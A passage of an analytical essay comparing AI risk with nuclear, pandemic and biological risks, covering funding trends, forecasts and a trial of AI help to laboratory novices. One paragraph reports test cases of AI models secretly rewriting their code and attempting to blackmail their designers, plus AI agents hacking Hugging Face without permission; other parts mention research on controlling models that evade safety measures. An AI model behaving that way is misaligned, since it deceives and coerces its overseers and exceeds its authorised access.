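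This is serious evidence against the idea that catastrophic risks are best tackled together. The fund had far more money than GCRI, and its staff were specialists who wanted the approach to work. But they looked for common ways to improve politics and communication, and never tested the grain stores and bunkers on Baum's list. They also still concluded that networks of people working on the same problem were a promising approach to every threat. That lesson is about how to organize the work, and it would apply to AI too.

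The fund closed its Middle East program because the program was unlikely to have "any measurable impact in the near term". Giving Evidence's reviewer, who disclosed a friendship with the program's former head, thought this was an impossible standard for such an old conflict. The talks that ended Colombia's civil war took four years and probably produced few visible results until they succeeded.

The fund could track progress on pandemics, even though Olsen admitted that it would be virtually impossible to prove the fund had prevented a major one. She cited a study that found the delay between the start of an outbreak and the first newspaper report had fallen from about 170 days in 1996 to about 23 in 2009. AI researchers in 2013 had no comparable measure of whether they were making the world safer. Even if the fund had accepted that AI was a global threat, an AI program might have ended for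 the same reason as its Middle East program.

According to Brilliant, Skoll had meant the fund to last five to seven years and wanted to attend fewer board meetings. Its closure was not a judgment on which threats mattered. Giving Evidence reported that the fund had spent its $100 million, but Brilliant said some money was left. The Skoll Foundation says the pandemic and climate programs became separate organizations and work on peace and security returned to the foundation.

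### A foundation that included AI

The Global Challenges Foundation, which Baum described as new in October 2013, covered many of the same dangers as the Skoll fund but also covered AI. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* has chapters on nuclear war, biological and chemical weapons, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, volcanic eruptions and AI. The report gives AI five pages, nuclear war four and climate change nine. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, AI has seven pages and nuclear war still has four.

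A foundation could therefore care about climate change and nuclear weapons and still take AI seriously. AI was much better known in 2020 than in 2009, so it is fairer to compare the 2021 report with the priorities that the Skoll Foundation announced that year, which did not include AI, than with Skoll's original list. But adding a chapter to a report costs little, and the 2021 edition also covered quantum computing and the chance of a black hole forming near Earth. To add AI to its threats, the Skoll fund would have had to hire people who understood the subject and spend less on something else.

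## Which side's arguments have later events supported?

Those who put AI first were right that it would become a danger governments had to deal with, and that almost nobody was funding work on it in 2013. Donors have since increased funding, so the argument from neglect is much weaker now. Those who wanted to work on every risk had a better case on nuclear weapons than they made at the time, and there is limited evidence for their claim that one risk can make another worse. No event has yet tested the AI-first case's most important claim, that a machine could quickly become superintelligent and kill everyone.

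### Fewer warheads, but not less risk

In October 2013 Baum told GiveWell that nuclear risk appeared to be falling because the world was moving towards fewer nuclear weapons. More countries were acquiring them, but the United States and Russia, which owned most of them, were cutting their stocks. He thought the trend would probably continue and that the arguments for complete disarmament might grow stronger.

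The total number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept falling, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated the total at 12,187 in January 2026. The number available for use had grown by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, although part of that increase came from a new assessment of Russian forces. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which announced these estimates, predicted that the total would probably start to rise in the coming years.

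Nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Kremlin said the next day that both sides wanted new talks soon. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that Washington had declined to discuss the offer under current conditions. The American government wanted a treaty that included China, but China refused to join. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive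 Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* noted that they set no timeline and did not mention arms reductions.

Baum's forecast was reasonable in 2013, when New START was in force and both countries were making cuts. His inference that fewer weapons would mean less risk was weaker, because a country with 1,000 warheads can misread a radar screen as easily as one with 5,000. The formula in his own study of inadvertent war did not include arsenal size.

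The factors in that study are not reassuring today. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, and SIPRI warned that some nuclear-armed states lack direct communication with each other. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

The failed forecast weakens the case for neglecting nuclear weapons more than it weakens Baum's case for a wide list. A donor who dropped nuclear weapons in 2013 because the danger seemed to be shrinking would now have to reconsider. The forecast's failure doesn't undermine Shulman's argument for AI, which relied on people surviving a nuclear war, not on the war becoming less likely.

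### A risk too speculative for governments

Baum had also warned that the US Department of Defense might find AI risk too speculative. Governments no longer treat it that way. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have bodies responsible for testing the most advanced AI models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, described these bodies in 2026 as small teams with the authority to test models but not yet the means to test for the right risks or compare results. It warned that mandates alone would produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". The charity was making grants to fill those gaps, so it had a reason to emphasize them.

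Governments have also taken up AI as one risk among several. The United Nations General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the dangers of building AI into nuclear command systems. A 2022 US law required that global catastrophic risks be assessed together, and the research organization RAND published such an assessment in 2024, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND's assessment is close to the comparison GCRI had struggled to get donors to fund.

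Most official interest came after AI began to do things that officials could test. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes two sets of tests that national institutes use, one for hacking skills and one for biology. Neither can show whether a superintelligence would turn against its makers, although the British institute also studies how to control models that try to evade safety measures. Baum's remark that officials want something tangible was therefore a fair description of how they think.

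### How useful was the early theory?

The Singularity Institute asked donors to fund theory about machines that nobody had built. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from deep learning, in which developers do not write down a goal in the way much of that theory assumed. They train a neural network by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its output improves, and they can't simply read its goals from those values. Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI needed an exact statement of what people value, and deep learning has not provided one.

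Later events have supported his warnings more than his plan. He thought that a machine might learn something other than what its makers intended and might hide this while it was weak. Coefficient Giving argues that experiments increasingly support such theoretical concerns. In artificial tests, some models have secretly rewritten their code or tried to blackmail their designers. Researchers built these tests to see whether a model would misbehave, so the results show that models can misbehave, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In 2026, AI agents also entered real computer systems without permission. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions one such case, a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

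Companies have let AI agents act by themselves, much as the systems administrator who answered Karnofsky did with his own programs. This counts against Karnofsky's hope that people might build superintelligent tools instead of agents. But Coefficient Giving reports that recent AI has given researchers useful tools, such as tools for proving that software is correct, which supports his expectation that better software would help with safety.

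Much of the safety research that Coefficient Giving counts among its successes is experimental, including tests for dangerous abilities and work by Redwood Research on safety measures that keep working even if a model tries to defeat them. Nobody could have run these experiments in 2012, because suitable models did not exist. But in 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had already described the problem that Redwood works on.

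The early money also helped support people who stayed in the field. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticized it, now works at Coefficient Giving. Donors in 2012 who expected a mathematical solution would have been disappointed, but those who wanted somebody to state the problem clearly and keep a few people working on it got more for their money. Coefficient Giving is not an independent judge of this record, because it has paid for a large part of the field.

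### Is AI still neglected?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly 900 times MIRI's whole budget in 2012, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants have also grown quickly:

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

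Other donors who care about catastrophic risk also favor AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimated that 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risk. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

Philanthropic funding for nuclear security has fallen. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, an undated post written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, put the total at perhaps $30 million, which is a rough guess. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, one donor now gives several times as much to AI safety as all donors give to nuclear security.

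The invented comparison of AI with nuclear risk favored AI by about 3,500 to one when AI received $1 million a year and nuclear risk $1 billion. If AI instead received $1 billion and nuclear risk $30 million, an extra $1 million would be log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014, of a doubling in funding for AI, and log₂(31/30), or about 0.047, of a doubling for nuclear risk. The proportional reduction in risk would therefore be about 33 times as large for nuclear risk as for AI. Since the example treats AI as five times as likely to cause extinction, spending the money on nuclear risk would do between six and seven times as much good.

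This result depends on leaving out governments. If they spend $1 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, the same formula still favors AI by about five to one. Government spending on biology is also far larger than philanthropic spending. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* treated a White House request for $88.2 billion for biodefence as one year's budget, but a commenter pointed out that it covered five years. That is still more than $17 billion a year, although the money was requested and not necessarily spent. The philanthropic figures also leave out the safety research that AI companies fund.

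A donor should count government money if it pays for the same things the donor would. Government money probably does so for vaccines and weapons inspections, but less so for unofficial talks between rival countries or independent research that criticizes official policy. Some of these projects are cheap. In October 2026, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* gave $80,000 for discussions and exercises on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war.

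The Singularity Institute claimed that AI was neglected, which was true at the time. In philanthropic funding, AI safety is still neglected compared with climate change, but no longer compared with nuclear security. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024.

### AI and biological weapons

Baum and his colleagues argued that risks interact, and the best-studied example today is the fear that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. There was good reason to worry, because an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do the laboratory work.

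*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that imitated stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

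The main test was whether a participant could finish three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three, which was not a significant difference.

The trial showed signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

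The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also gave participants materials and a working laboratory, which a terrorist would have to obtain. They tested beginners instead of people with some training, who might benefit more from the same models.

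AI makes a much clearer difference to tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as beginners with only the internet. Newer models may also be more useful in the laboratory. The developer Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that neither its own model nor a rival model gave beginners material help in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. But the study can't rule out a real effect, because it was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody carried out the plans. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

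Forecasters had expected more from AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was a success rate of 27% with AI, about five times the actual rate. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI made success five times as likely, they roughly doubled their estimate.

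AI could increase biological risk, as the argument about interactions suggests, but researchers have not yet measured a substantial increase in the laboratory. The link between AI and nuclear war, which Tegmark worried about, is also uncertain. Kristensen and Korda wrote that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They cited the common assumption that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not launch decisions, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

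### What COVID-19 tested

COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's looser standard, since estimates of excess deaths run well above ten million. It arrived almost exactly ten years after Brilliant urged people to take seriously a 10% chance of a severe pandemic. The experts behind that figure were right about the kind of danger, though they were thinking of influenza rather than a coronavirus.

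The pandemic was a poor test of the precautions on Baum's list. Most farms and food suppliers kept working, so survival did not depend on large grain stores or bunkers. Goodwill between nations would have been useful, but governments competed for masks and vaccines. A general precaution can be worth having even if one disaster does not call for it.

One of the most valuable preparations, the years of work on messenger RNA vaccines, was narrower. Scientists can adapt these vaccines to a new virus once they know its genetic sequence. Regulators authorized the first one against COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the sequence. The technology could help against many diseases, but it would do nothing to stop a nuclear war or a hostile AI. This supports preparing for a family of similar disasters more than for all disasters at once. The Skoll fund had reached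 a similar conclusion about the threats it worked on.

Baum also suggested to GiveWell that a smaller catastrophe could draw attention to a problem and help prevent a larger one. COVID-19 should have been an ideal case, but Coefficient Giving committed only $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, four years after the pandemic began. Its biosecurity grants have since grown about as fast as its AI grants, so the pandemic is probably not the main reason for the increase. We would not expect this from Baum's suggestion, though one donor's grants can't show how the whole world responded.

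### Estimates across the risks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked for the same kind of estimates as the 2008 Oxford survey. Its participants included specialists in each risk and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The specialists' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 3% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear war. The superforecasters' were 0.38% and 0.074%. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the specialists' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

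The ranking of the risks changed with the severity threshold, as it had in 2008. For a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters put nuclear war first, at 4%, with AI at about 2%. The specialists still put AI first, at 12%, with nuclear war at 8%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would rank AI above nuclear war only if they considered extinction far worse than a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

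The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their extinction estimates. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the forecast period. AI reached that standard in 2025, before the period ended. But they overestimated how much AI would help untrained people in a laboratory. They expected 16% of beginners with AI to succeed in the biology trial, and only 5.2% did. An AI that caused extinction would have to succeed both on paper and in the laboratory, so these mistakes do not show whether the extinction estimates are too high or too low.

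The risk categories have become harder to separate. If somebody used AI to make a deadly virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under biology. However the danger was classified, a donor could reduce it by funding safer AI models or better defences against disease. This supports Baum's preference for ranking actions instead of risks.

Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI in the 2008 survey, but nobody has built the self-copying machines that the Lifeboat Foundation's members feared. A donor relying on the survey could not have known which would become a practical concern first.
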